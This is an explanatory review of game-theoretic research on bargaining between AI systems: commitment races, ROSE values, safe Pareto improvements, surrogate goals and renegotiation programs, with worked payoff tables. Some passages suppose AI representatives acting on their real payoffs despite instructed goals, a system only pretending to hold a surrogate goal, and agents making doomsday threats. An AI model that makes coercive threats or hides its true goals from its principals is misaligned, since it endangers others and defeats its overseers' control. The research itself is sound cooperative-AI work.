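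The protection is incomplete because a threat can still work if it is conditional, so that A's action ruins every response except the one she wants. Diffractor acknowledged this but argued that the threatener's benefit would at least depend on what she could gain for herself, not on how much she could hurt the other side. Some games also have several ROSE outcomes, so the parties must choose among them. Diffractor tentatively suggested bargaining over that choice in further rounds, each with a better fallback than the last, so that the parties would soon be arguing over very small amounts.

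A fairness standard that never rewards threats of destruction can leave a seller with little once the work is done. One reader gave the example of a baker with a loaf that he will throw away if he doesn't sell it, and a customer whose only possible action is to pay him. The ROSE value gives the baker almost nothing, since paying him more would reward a threat to destroy the bread. He can cover his costs only by agreeing on a price before he bakes.

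A new standard doesn't end the disagreement over standards either. In the division where B can use only 5 units, A would take all 10 if she dictated the terms, while B would take 5 and leave A the other 5. The ROSE outcome is the average of these two divisions, 7.5 for A and 2.5 for B. This gives A an even better argument for a large share. If she adopts ROSE and B keeps to Nash's solution, their demands total 12.5 units, more than the 10 available.

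### Stopping a small overlap from growing

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes commitments that limit the damage when they clash. Each party chooses a share without looking at the other's choice, and commits to a rule for what to do if the two claims overlap. In the main example, both claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then a further 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%.

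Cutting both shares to 49% leaves each party 2 points short, so each destroys another 1% of the pie from the other's share. Each cut increases both shortfalls and leads to another cut half as large, and the shares settle at 47%. The parties lose 6% of the pie over a 2% overlap, which is far better than losing all of it.

The additional cuts discourage exaggeration. If each party destroyed only what the other took above 49%, someone could claim 70% at no risk. They would get 70% from a partner who asked for 30%, and otherwise the same 49% they would have got with a modest claim. Armstrong's version has the same weakness, because a party's own claim does not affect what it receives.

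The method suits small overlaps better than large ones. With these penalties, the total loss is three times the overlap. If A claims 6.67 of the 10 units and B claims 5, A gets 3.33 and B gets 1.67, so they lose half the total. Graded refusal would leave both with more. If both claimed 6.67, they would lose everything. The proposal therefore depends on highly capable agents predicting each other well enough to make nearly compatible claims.

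Within days of publishing the proposal in April 2025, its author found a flaw that might be fatal. The plan requires both parties to commit before learning what the other will do, and not to yield afterward. But a party could make an exception and yield to any rival who made a rigid ultimatum before realising that such an exception might exist. Like the escape clause discussed earlier, the exception seems to have no downside when the rival didn't know about it. Yet if enough parties reason this way, an agent that makes an ultimatum early and in ignorance wins, and the commitment race returns. The author still thought the rule could keep a small overlap from escalating, but no longer claimed it would remove the incentive to race.

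### Unknown payoffs and self-serving standards

All these methods assume that each party knows how much the other values the possible outcomes. In graded refusal, B needs to know what A would get if he refused. Suppose he thinks she would get nothing, but she has another offer worth 2. If he accepts her demand for 6.67 just under 75% of the time, she expects almost 5.5, so she gains by making the unfair demand. He would have to accept less than about 64% of the time to prevent this. Yudkowsky gives the example of a buyer who can go next door and get the same unfair discount again.

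If B is unsure, he can refuse often enough to cover the worst case, but this causes more conflict. Asking A doesn't help much, because she has a reason to mislead him. If he underestimates her other offer, he will accept her demand more often than he should. B can gain by lying too. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he would get 5 instead of 3.33 if he could convince A that he had a use for all 10 units. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get agents to disclose their preferences honestly, and that their own agents knew each other's rewards.

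A party might also adopt a fairness standard out of self-interest. Graded refusal gives some protection against this, since A gains nothing by claiming 6.67 from a responder who is known to hold firmly to 5. But the rule does not stop the responder from choosing a self-serving standard. Suppose each party has persuaded itself that it deserves 7 of the 10 units. If A makes the offer and claims 7, B thinks her fair share is 3, so he accepts only 43% of the time. She expects 3 and he expects about 1.29. He would also refuse an equal split 40% of the time.

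Self-serving standards become more dangerous if the parties can influence each other's choice of standard. If A adopts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution early and B sees this, B can avoid the risk of refusal by deciding that 3.33 is fair after all. A then gains 1.67 units by having settled on a standard first, and B has the same reason to settle on his before hearing hers. Yudkowsky advises choosing what counts as fair, and how far to compromise, without adjusting either in ways that reward the other side for skewing its claims. If both parties follow this advice but start with different standards, they will sometimes refuse each other's offers, and neither can prevent this alone without inviting larger demands.

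## Safe Pareto improvements

Two parties who cannot agree on a fair division may still agree that fighting over it is a waste. Suppose A and B have each committed to demanding 6 of 10 units, and both get nothing if their demands are incompatible. Each refuses to ask for less, because a party known to back down invites larger demands. But they could keep their demands and change what happens when those demands conflict, for example by taking 4 units each.

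DiGiovanni describes a safe Pareto improvement for AI systems that can make binding commitments. They bargain as they would have otherwise, but if bargaining fails, they simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one. Single combat, in which two champions fight in place of two armies, is a partial historical precedent.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). It leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have played the original game, so the parties don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

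### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or send only its leader. If both demand the desert, a devastating war follows when both have armies but not when neither does. A country with an army can invade one without. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

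| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs come from Oesterheld and Conitzer's long draft of December 2021. In their conference version, war has a payoff of −5, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

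Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both raise one. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left, which have the structure of Chicken. If the countries randomise, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, they go to war one time in 16, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75.

The two parliaments leave the decision to representatives, Alice and Bob, whose judgment they trust more than their own. By default, each parliament would tell its representative to do whatever is best for the country. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different pair of instructions. Alice and Bob must not raise an army, and they must treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war. They then face this game:

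| | Bob demands | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as for the armed options, so if Alice would have demanded the desert with an army, she should now demand it without one. But when both demand it, the countries actually get 1 each, because neither has an army to fight with. If Alice and Bob randomise as before, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

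Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because if Aliceland disarmed regardless, Bobbesia could raise an army and get 5. Like the matching programs described earlier, each instruction is to play the new game if the other side's instruction is the same, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that parties can reach any SPI through a program equilibrium of this kind if the original game would have given each of them at least its minimax payoff.

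### What "safe" means

The formal definition separates the original parties, who care about the outcome, from the representatives, who play the game. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play a game G. The original parties don't know Π and may not even be able to assign probabilities to it, since that would mean solving the equilibrium selection problem they wanted to leave to the representatives.

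A new game G′ is an SPI on G if every original party is certain to get at least as much from Π(G′) as from Π(G). The comparison uses the parties' own payoffs, not the ones they told the representatives to pursue. The SPI is strict if some party also has a chance of getting more. In the basic setting, the representatives can choose only actions from the original game, though G′ may attach different payoffs to those actions. A game can have several SPIs that favour different parties, which creates another selection problem.

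If the parties could agree on the odds, they would have a simpler option than the SPI. Two parliaments that each expect 0.75 could agree that both will refrain, which gives them 1 each. But if each parliament has great faith in its own representative and expects 1.5, no fixed agreement can satisfy both, because no outcome of the Demand Game gives the two countries more than 2 in total. They can still accept the SPI, because it changes only what happens when their representatives would have gone to war.

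To be certain of an improvement without knowing Π, the parties need some link between how the representatives would play one game and how they would play another. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a link an outcome correspondence, a function Φ that maps each outcome of G to the set of outcomes of G′ that could occur in its place. They write G ∼Φ G′ if the outcome of G′ is certain to be in Φ(o), where o is the outcome G would have had. G′ is an SPI on G if and only if G ∼Φ G′ for some Φ that maps each outcome of G only to outcomes that are at least as good for every party.

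Two assumptions supply these links:

- **Elimination.** Representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing one from the game does not change how they play.
- **Isomorphism.** If two games have no strictly dominated actions and are isomorphic, representatives play them in corresponding ways. Games are isomorphic if their actions can be paired so that each player's payoffs in one equal a positive multiple of that player's payoffs in the other, plus a constant.

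In the Demand Game, elimination removes the unarmed options from the original game, and isomorphism pairs the armed options with the unarmed ones in the new game. Together they give this correspondence:

| Outcome under the original instructions | Outcome under the new instructions | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand with armies | Both demand without armies | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
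| Only Aliceland demands | Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Elimination is a standard assumption in game theory, but Oesterheld and Conitzer note that it becomes implausible if the representatives can make commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating can make sense even though cheating dominates in any single round. The parties can therefore rely on the argument only if their representatives play the game once and cannot start a commitment race of their own.

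The isomorphism assumption has to be stated carefully when a game has symmetries. Rock-paper-scissors is isomorphic to itself if rock stands for paper, paper for scissors and scissors for rock. Someone who plays rock can't also be playing paper, so the assumption is only that at least one of the possible pairings holds. This is enough to establish an SPI, because if one pairing makes every outcome at least as good for everyone, all of them do.

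### What safety rules out

In Chicken, drivers who randomise expect 2.83 each, and they would get 3 each if they agreed to always swerve. That agreement is not an SPI, because a driver who would have gone straight while the other swerved gets 3 instead of 4. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a similar game to prove that some agreements raise everyone's average payoff by more than any SPI can.

In Chicken, an SPI can only replace the crash, since the other three outcomes are already efficient. For example, a coin toss could decide which driver goes straight whenever both would have done so. Each driver's expected payoff is then 2.92. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that real games of Chicken may not allow even this. If drivers play to be admired for risking their lives, a coin toss that removes the risk may also remove the admiration.

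SPIs can also be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with only two players. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Removing the dominated actions is easy. The hard part is matching the remaining actions with actions of the original game so that no outcome gets worse for anyone, which is at least as hard as finding a copy of one network inside another.

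The search gets harder as more actions survive elimination. If a game has m actions across all players and l of them survive, the search takes on the order of m^l steps. That is 8⁴, or about 4,000, for the Demand Game, and about 10³² for a game with 40 actions of which 20 survive.

The search becomes easy if the parties can invent new options. They can have the representatives choose among meaningless labels, while the parties decide what each combination of labels leads to, including lotteries over the original outcomes. The parties then only need to find a wasteful outcome that might occur and replace it with a better one. A computer can do this quickly even for large games.

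### Changes that one party can make alone

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions, but in other games one party can create an SPI by changing only its own. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with two parties, A and B, whose robots share a resource. Each robot chooses between two projects. The robots work best when they choose the same one, but A prefers the first project and B the second. A's robot always gains by stealing some of the resource, so B's robot guards it, which slows both robots down. If both choose the first project, A gets 4 and B gets 2. If both choose the second, A gets 2 and B gets 4.

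Suppose A forbids her robot to steal. B's robot no longer needs to guard the resource, so the payoffs rise to 5 for A and 3 for B on A's project, and to 3 for A and 5 for B on B's. But A's payoffs do not all rise by the same amount, so her robot might now choose projects differently, which could leave B worse off. A therefore also tells her robot to value the combinations of projects as it did before. The robots should then choose the same projects as they would have without the new instructions, and both owners gain.

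If only one party can commit, it could take the lead and leave the others to adapt. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the others may retaliate if a commitment leaves them worse off, as people often do in the ultimatum game, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion. An SPI leaves no one worse off, so it gives them no reason to retaliate.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a way to make threats less harmful. In DiGiovanni's description, an agent designs its successor to care about a new goal slightly more than about the agent's own goal. The agent hopes that threateners will then target the new goal, while the successor makes the same concessions as it would have without that goal.

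Suppose A owns a warehouse worth 10 units to her. B demands 2 units and commits to burning the warehouse down if she refuses. Burning it would cost him 1 unit. A has handed her negotiations to an AI system that gives in to such threats 60% of the time. B expects to gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 from making the threat, and A expects to lose 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2.

A now redesigns the system to treat losing a worthless glass ball as just as bad as losing the warehouse. B can threaten to smash the ball instead. The table shows how the result depends on how much B loses by smashing it and how often the system gives in.

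| B's threat | Cost to B of carrying it out | How often the system gives in | B expects to gain | A expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn the warehouse | 1 | 60% | 0.80 | 5.20 |
| Smash the ball | 1 | 60% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Smash the ball | 0.9 | 60% | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Smash the ball | 0.9 | 50% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Smash the ball | 0.9 | 80% | 1.42 | 1.60 |

If smashing the ball costs B slightly less than burning the warehouse, he has a reason to switch targets, which he would lack if the costs were equal. Switching gains him 0.04 and reduces A's expected loss by 4, because the threats he carries out no longer destroy anything she values. In DiGiovanni's description, the successor's slightly greater concern for the new goal is likewise meant to make it the more attractive target.

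The system also has to give in to threats against the ball as often as to threats against the warehouse. If it gave in only half the time, B would expect 0.55 and would go back to threatening the warehouse. If it gave in 80% of the time, A would pay more and might attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. If preparing any threat cost B 1 unit, for example, he would gain from threatening the ball but not the warehouse. The same would be true if the system gave in equally often but smashing the ball cost B nothing, since he would then expect 1.2. The surrogate threat should therefore be only slightly cheaper for B to carry out.

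This requires B to believe that the system really cares about the ball. If he suspects that A has only told it to pretend, he will expect it to refuse and will threaten the warehouse instead.

### The Seaway Dispute

It may be possible to inspect an AI system's goals, but it is much harder to show that a government or a committee is acting on payoffs other than its own. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) therefore look for SPIs based on ex post verifiable commitments, promises that others can check afterwards from what the parties did. With such commitments, the parties can play the game themselves.

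In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country can claim the full seaway or only the disputed part, and can do so by announcement or by sending its navy. If only one country claims the full seaway, the international outrage leaves it with −10 and gives the other 10. Whatever the other country does, announcing a partial claim is better than making a full one, so elimination leaves this game:

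| | B announces | B sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A sends navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

The countries could still benefit from the full claims by agreeing to use them. If both claim the full seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. The total of 7 is higher than in any outcome of the smaller game. But the countries can't agree on a fixed plan if each expects to win the dispute and get 5, since no plan gives both more than 3.5.

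Instead, the countries can agree to settle the dispute with a token game. Each privately writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the countries have promised in advance to follow a plan that depends on both words and uses a lottery everyone can observe.

| What the papers say | What the countries then do | Payoffs | Payoffs in the original game |
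|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 20%: both announce partial claims. 80%: both make full claims, and each country is equally likely to be the only one that sends its navy | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 2 |
| A "navy", B "announce" | Both make full claims. A alone sends its navy with probability 2/3, and B alone with probability 1/3 | 5, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Both "navy" | 50%: both announce partial claims. 50%: both send their navies to make partial claims | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |

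If only B writes "navy", the plan and payoffs are reversed. Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2, so the two games are isomorphic. If the countries play them in corresponding ways, neither can end up worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 workshop version gives −5.5 for the last row, from a lottery with a 5/8 chance of war. This does not fit the formula, and the published version corrects it to −4.

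If the countries randomise, each chooses its navy 3/13 of the time in either game. In the original game, they fight in about 5.3% of disputes and each expects a payoff of 1.54. In the token game, only half of the clashes on paper lead to a real war, so they fight in about 2.7% of disputes and each expects a payoff of 2.92.

The clash on paper must still do harm. Suppose the countries made it harmless by giving each country 2 when both write "navy". If the other country wrote "announce", a country would then get 5 by writing "navy" and 3.2 by writing "announce". If the other wrote "navy", it would get 2 whichever it wrote. Both would therefore have good reason to write "navy", and a country that would have won 5 in the original game would get 2. The Demand Game avoids this problem only because Alice and Bob act on payoffs that differ from their countries' own.

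Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no token game is an SPI if two players could already reach two or more different efficient outcomes after elimination. An efficient outcome has to keep its payoffs, since nothing can improve on it. An isomorphism applies a linear function, such as 0.6v + 2, to each player's payoffs, and a linear function that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged. In Chicken, the outcomes 3/3, 4/1 and 1/4 are all efficient, so no token game can make the crash less bad. The same holds for the division game, where 6/4 and 4/6 are both efficient. The result doesn't apply to the seaway, where the countries can improve even on 5/0.

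### Disarmament and promises about defaults

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare token games with two other kinds of commitment. The simplest is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. In their example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in it. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is less flexible and worse for both. If Alice credibly gives up loopholes, perhaps by promising friends whose good opinion she values, Bob can accept a more complicated contract.

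They still have to bargain over the terms, and excessive demands can still prevent a good deal, but each gets exactly 1 more in every outcome. With the payoffs in the published example, Bob is indifferent between the two types of contract once the loopholes are gone. The argument strictly requires him to gain at least a little from the flexible one.

The other kind is default-conditional commitment, in which a party reveals what it would have done and promises to do something else that depends on what it reveals. In Chicken, the drivers could promise to toss a coin if both would otherwise have gone straight. In the two-robot example, A could promise that her robot will work on whichever project it would have chosen anyway, but without stealing.

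If every party can credibly reveal its default, an SPI exists whenever any outcome that survives elimination is inefficient. That includes Chicken and the division game, where token games fail. But the parties must be able to prove what they would have done in a game they will not play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest this is possible if, for example, everyone knows that a player was going to copy a public figure or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Using programs that others can read is another way to prove this, because the code can specify a demand separately from what the program does after a clash.

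| Commitment | What others must be able to check | How hard it is to find an SPI |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions to representatives | The instructions, and whether the representatives act on them | NP-complete |
| Disarmament | That nobody used a forbidden action | NP-complete |
| Token game with lotteries | The tokens, the lottery and the final actions | Fast |
| Token game without lotteries | The tokens and the final actions | Fast for any fixed number of players |
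| Default-conditional, one party | What that party would have done, and its final action | At least as hard as an NP-complete problem |
| Default-conditional, all parties | What everyone would have done, and the final actions | One exists if any surviving outcome is inefficient |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that even checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Researchers commonly believe that this problem is easier than NP-complete problems, but that no fast method solves it in every case.

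### Would cheaper conflict change the demands?

Every SPI above assumes that the players will act as they would have in the original game, except where the new game is plainly better whatever happens. This assumption may seem doubtful, since the players know that conflict is now less harmful.

The token game largely resolves this worry for players who care only about payoffs. In the original dispute, a country that sends its navy gains 3 if the other only announces, and loses 10 if the other sends its navy too. In the token game, it gains 1.8 or loses 6. Both amounts are smaller by the same proportion, so in either game sending the navy is worthwhile if the chance of meeting the other navy is below 3/13.

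This holds only if the parties are right about the payoffs, though a moderate error may not matter much. Suppose everyone thinks war is worth −10 to B when it is really worth −6. In the original game, B would send his navy if he thought the chance of meeting A's navy was below 33%. In the token game, the threshold is 31%.

But equal incentives do not guarantee equal behaviour when a game has several equilibria. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that representatives could satisfy both assumptions by imagining that each of them owns a book that recommends an action for every type of game without dominated actions. Representatives who remove the dominated actions from a game and then follow the book will always play isomorphic games in corresponding ways. This proves that the assumptions are consistent, but not that real negotiators behave this way.

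Focal points are a reason to think that people might not play isomorphic games the same way. In the experiments described earlier, people's choices depended on labels and positions that had no effect on the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that matters as extra information, separate from the game itself. The isomorphism assumption would then either not apply to such games or require some way of translating the context along with the actions. The theorem would still hold, but it would cover fewer cases. For example, demanding a desert with an army hardly feels the same as sending a leader to ask for it. If Alice is bolder without an army, Bobbesia may fail to get a desert that it would otherwise have won.

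Another risk is that representatives told to act on artificial payoffs will act on the real ones instead. In the Demand Game, Alice has to treat an unarmed clash as worth −3, although Aliceland actually gets 1. If she and Bob acted on the real payoffs, each would do better to demand the desert whatever the other did, so both countries would always get 1. That is more than the 0.75 they would expect from randomising in the original game, but a country that would have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2, so the change would no longer be safe. To prevent this, the parliaments need to tie their representatives' pay to the artificial payoffs or, if the representatives are AI systems, give them goals that match those payoffs.

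A promise to soften conflict can also lead parties who have not yet made their demands to ask for more. If A and B agree that any clash over the 10 units will leave them with 4 each, as in the example at the start, a demand for 6 becomes much less risky. A party that makes it gets 6 if the other asks for 4, and 4 instead of nothing if the demands clash. So two parties that would have split the units equally may both demand 6 and end up with 4 each. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks.

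DiGiovanni considers a safeguard in which a party makes the same demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part in the SPI. A party that demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part could still fail this test, if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would refuse. Its higher demand could then cause a real conflict with someone who doesn't use SPIs.

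Whether a surrogate goal raises demands may depend on the order of events. If A gives her system the surrogate goal first and then lets it decide what to demand, the system has something to lose from a threat against the glass ball, so it will be as cautious as before. If she sets the demands herself after arranging for threats to target the ball, she has nothing to lose by asking for more.

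## Whether each party would accept a safe Pareto improvement

If every party adopts an SPI, none of them ends up worse off than it would have been. But each party decides for itself, and it may have reasons to refuse. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems are bargaining over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands half the say whatever happens. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could agree that if their demands clash, each may try to seize control but neither will use the device. Both would prefer that to the device, yet A might still turn the agreement down for any of three reasons:

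- B may take part but demand more than he otherwise would, because a clash has become less dangerous.
- B may stay out and demand more from A because she takes part.
- Both may take part but insist on different SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) illustrates the selection problem with two countries disputing a territory, which they could allocate by lottery instead of war. Country A will accept only a lottery whose odds match its chance of winning a war, and Country B will accept only even odds. Both would prefer either lottery to war, but they go to war because they cannot agree on one.

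A can guard against a partner who raises his demand by taking part only if he demands no more than he would have if she had stayed out. This condition does not address a rival who stays out, and it does not determine which SPI the parties should use.

### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for strategies that each party would choose on its own despite these risks. They work with program games and assume only that each party chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs about what the other will submit, not that the parties reach a program equilibrium. They call the result a subjective equilibrium. The beliefs can be wrong, so the parties can clash, as the two AI assistants did earlier when each insisted on its owner's favourite meeting slot.

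A renegotiation program keeps its original demand but, if conflict results, proposes a less costly outcome to other programs of the same kind. In plain pseudocode:

```
if the other program is not a renegotiation program:
    run my original program against it
otherwise:
    work out what our two original programs would do
    if we both propose the same improvement on that outcome:
        play my part of the improvement
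    otherwise:
        play my part of the original outcome
```

In the meeting example, both programs could propose the third slot, which is worth 1 to each owner, whenever the original programs pick different slots. Each assistant would still insist on its owner's favourite, but the owners would now meet.

Suppose A has a program that demands 5 of 10 units, and she is deciding whether to put it inside a renegotiation program. If B's program does not renegotiate, hers makes the same demand as before. If his renegotiates but its proposal differs from hers, both programs go back to their original demands. If the proposals match, both parties get at least as much as they would have without renegotiating. So A loses nothing by switching, as long as B's program treats her new program as it would have treated the old one.

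This argument shows only that A does no worse by switching. To conclude that she would switch, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a party that expects the same payoff either way will choose the program that renegotiates. That seems reasonable if renegotiating takes no extra effort, but even a little work writing or checking the extra code could dissuade a party that thinks a clash is very unlikely.

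### Proposing a set of outcomes

The simple version works only if both programs specify exactly the same improvement. Suppose A demands 5 of the 10 units, B demands 8, and conflict gives each of them −10. After the clash, A proposes 5/5 and B proposes 2/8. The proposals differ, so both get −10.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks a shared outcome, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for both parties. If A accepts anything that gives B at most 5, and B accepts anything that gives A at most 2, the best shared outcome gives A 2 and B 5. They waste 3 units but avoid the conflict.

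The parties need to use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither has much reason to care which one, because a party can undo any bias in the rule by changing its set. If the rule favours A, for example, B can leave out the outcomes he wants to avoid.

### The minimum-payoff guarantee

A might be less generous than in that example. If she thinks B may well give in completely, she will not want to offer him 5 units he might not have insisted on. Her least generous option is to accept only outcomes in which B gets nothing, such as 10 units for her and none for him. If B does the same, the sets of outcomes they accept do not overlap, and they fight.

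Each of them can avoid this at no risk by also accepting an outcome in which both get nothing, for example by leaving all 10 units unclaimed. If B is willing to let A have everything, the overlap contains both 10/0 and 0/0. The selection rule must pick 10/0, since it is better for A and no worse for B. If B is as stubborn as A, the overlap contains only 0/0, and each gets 0 instead of −10.

In general, each party gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive across all efficient outcomes. Following the economist Matthew Rabin, DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these lowest payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. Here, every efficient outcome divides all 10 units, and the worst division for either party gives it 0, the same as it would get by conceding everything.

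A's program cannot simply add 0/0 to her set against every opponent. Suppose one version of B's program would have agreed to an outcome worth 3 to A and −2 to B, such as a limited fight that she usually wins. If both sets also contained 0/0, the rule might pick that, and she would lose 3. Her set therefore has to depend on B's. Her program works out what the two of them would otherwise have reached and adds outcomes that meet two conditions:

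1. A gets at least as much as she would have got, and at least 0.
2. B gets exactly what he would have got, or 0 if that is higher.

If B would have accepted −2, she adds outcomes that give him 0 and her 3 or more. If he would have fought, she adds every outcome from 0/0 to 10/0.

The proof compares A's payoff with and without these additions. If B accepts none of them, nothing changes. If he accepts some, they are at least as good for both parties as the outcome they replace. DiGiovanni and colleagues require a selection rule that does not respond to such additions by choosing something worse for either party, so making them cannot leave A worse off. The same holds for B, and once both have made their additions, neither can end up below 0. The proof also covers games with more than two parties.

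How much this is worth depends on how bad conflict would have been.

| Game | Each party's payoff from conflict | Lowest payoff in any efficient outcome | Gain from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 10 units, conflict costs each party 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Chicken | −10 | 1 | 11 |
| Choosing a meeting slot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dividing 10 units, both get nothing after a clash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Territory worth 10, even odds in a war that costs each party 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

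The guarantee rules out outcomes that are worse for everyone than surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutual assured destruction, where both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. The guarantee rules out no outcomes in the ordinary division game, nor does it rule out a war that each country prefers to giving up the territory. The parties may still find improvements in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee any.

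Renegotiating many times also does not guarantee more, even if the programs have to improve both payoffs in every round. Suppose each party believes that the other will accept only slightly more than nothing by the last round. Each then concedes as little as possible until then. A hundred rounds that each add 0.001 to both payoffs would leave each party with only 0.1.

### Why the fallback does not reward higher demands

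A's fallback gives B no more than he would get by conceding everything to her. If she holds to her demand for 5, he gets 5 by demanding 5 and nothing by demanding 8. He therefore never gains by making a demand he knows she will reject. If her fallback gave him 5, he could demand 8 at no risk, because he would get 8 if she gave way and 5 if she did not.

However, even a fallback that doesn't reward a clash makes the parties less afraid of one. Suppose B is unsure whether A will demand 2 or 5. He can demand 5 and be certain of getting it, or demand 8 and risk a clash. The table shows how confident he must be that she will demand only 2 for demanding 8 to be worthwhile.

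| B's payoff after a clash | Chance of A demanding 2 that makes a demand for 8 worthwhile |
|---|---|
| −10 | Above 83% |
| 0 | Above 62.5% |
| 2 | Above 50% |
| 5 | Any chance at all |

If B thinks the chance is 70%, he demands 5 when he would lose 10 in a clash, and 8 when he expects the fallback. He still would not profit from a clash, but the fallback reduces what he loses if he gambles on A's weakness and is wrong. The theorem allows for this because it takes B's beliefs and original demand as given, and shows that A cannot make her own position worse by offering the fallback. Since B chooses his program without seeing hers, his demand depends on what he expects her to do, and she cannot change that by refusing to take part.

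### What the result assumes

The result requires the parties to commit simultaneously, or at least without influencing each other. Macé and colleagues add that each party must either believe that its own choice reveals almost nothing about the others' choices, or ignore what it reveals. The result covers Schelling's letters when they cross in the post, but not a driver who locks her wheel while her rival watches. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument does not seem to require simultaneous commitment, but says this needs checking. A party that announces its commitment first may change what the others choose, and advanced AI systems might respond to the reasoning behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

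The parties must also be certain that others will not punish them for taking part. DiGiovanni defends this assumption by arguing that A can offer her fallback only to rivals who do not bargain harder against SPI users. A rival who bargained harder would lose the fallback, which would defeat the purpose of doing so. But this defence supposes that B examines the terms of A's program. James Faville and Lukas Finnveden pointed out that B might check only whether A uses SPIs at all, fearing that responding to finer details would let her exploit him. Soto raised the same worry about updateless agents.

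Suppose B stays out of the SPI and demands 8 from anyone who takes part but 5 from everyone else. If A demands 5 and takes part, she gets −10 instead of 5, a loss of 15. If her rival also takes part and they would otherwise have fought, taking part gains her 10. She should therefore take part only if she thinks that such a fight is at least one and a half times as likely as meeting a rival who punishes participants. The assumption that nobody punishes participants sets the probability of meeting such a rival to zero.

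Finally, each party must be able to verify how the other's program would have behaved in situations that never arose. A has to know what B would have demanded if she had stayed out, or she can't tell whether he raised his demand because she took part. If she can read his program's code, she can work out how it would respond to a different program. But with a government or an opaque neural network, she can usually see only what it did. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might help, because checking that an AI system has the new goal and full control of the bargaining may be easier than checking every hypothetical response.

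Macé and colleagues also assume that everyone finds the commitments fully credible and knows everyone's payoffs. They expect programs that conditionally disclose private information could relax the assumption about payoffs.

### A flaw in the fallback offer

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges a flaw in the paper's Algorithm 2, which uses conditional sets. Finnveden noticed that A's program offers its fallback to any program of the same type, however aggressively that program renegotiates. This undermines the assumption that B will not respond to the offer by accepting fewer outcomes.

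For example, suppose A and B clash and would then have settled on 4 units each. B could instead refuse everything except 2 for A and 6 for himself. If A refused, he would get −10 without her fallback and 0 with it. If he thinks there is a 70% chance that she will accept, holding out is worth 1.2 on average without the fallback, which is less than the 4 he would get by settling, and 4.2 with it, which is more. The fallback was supposed to leave A no worse off, but it could leave her with 2 units instead of 4.

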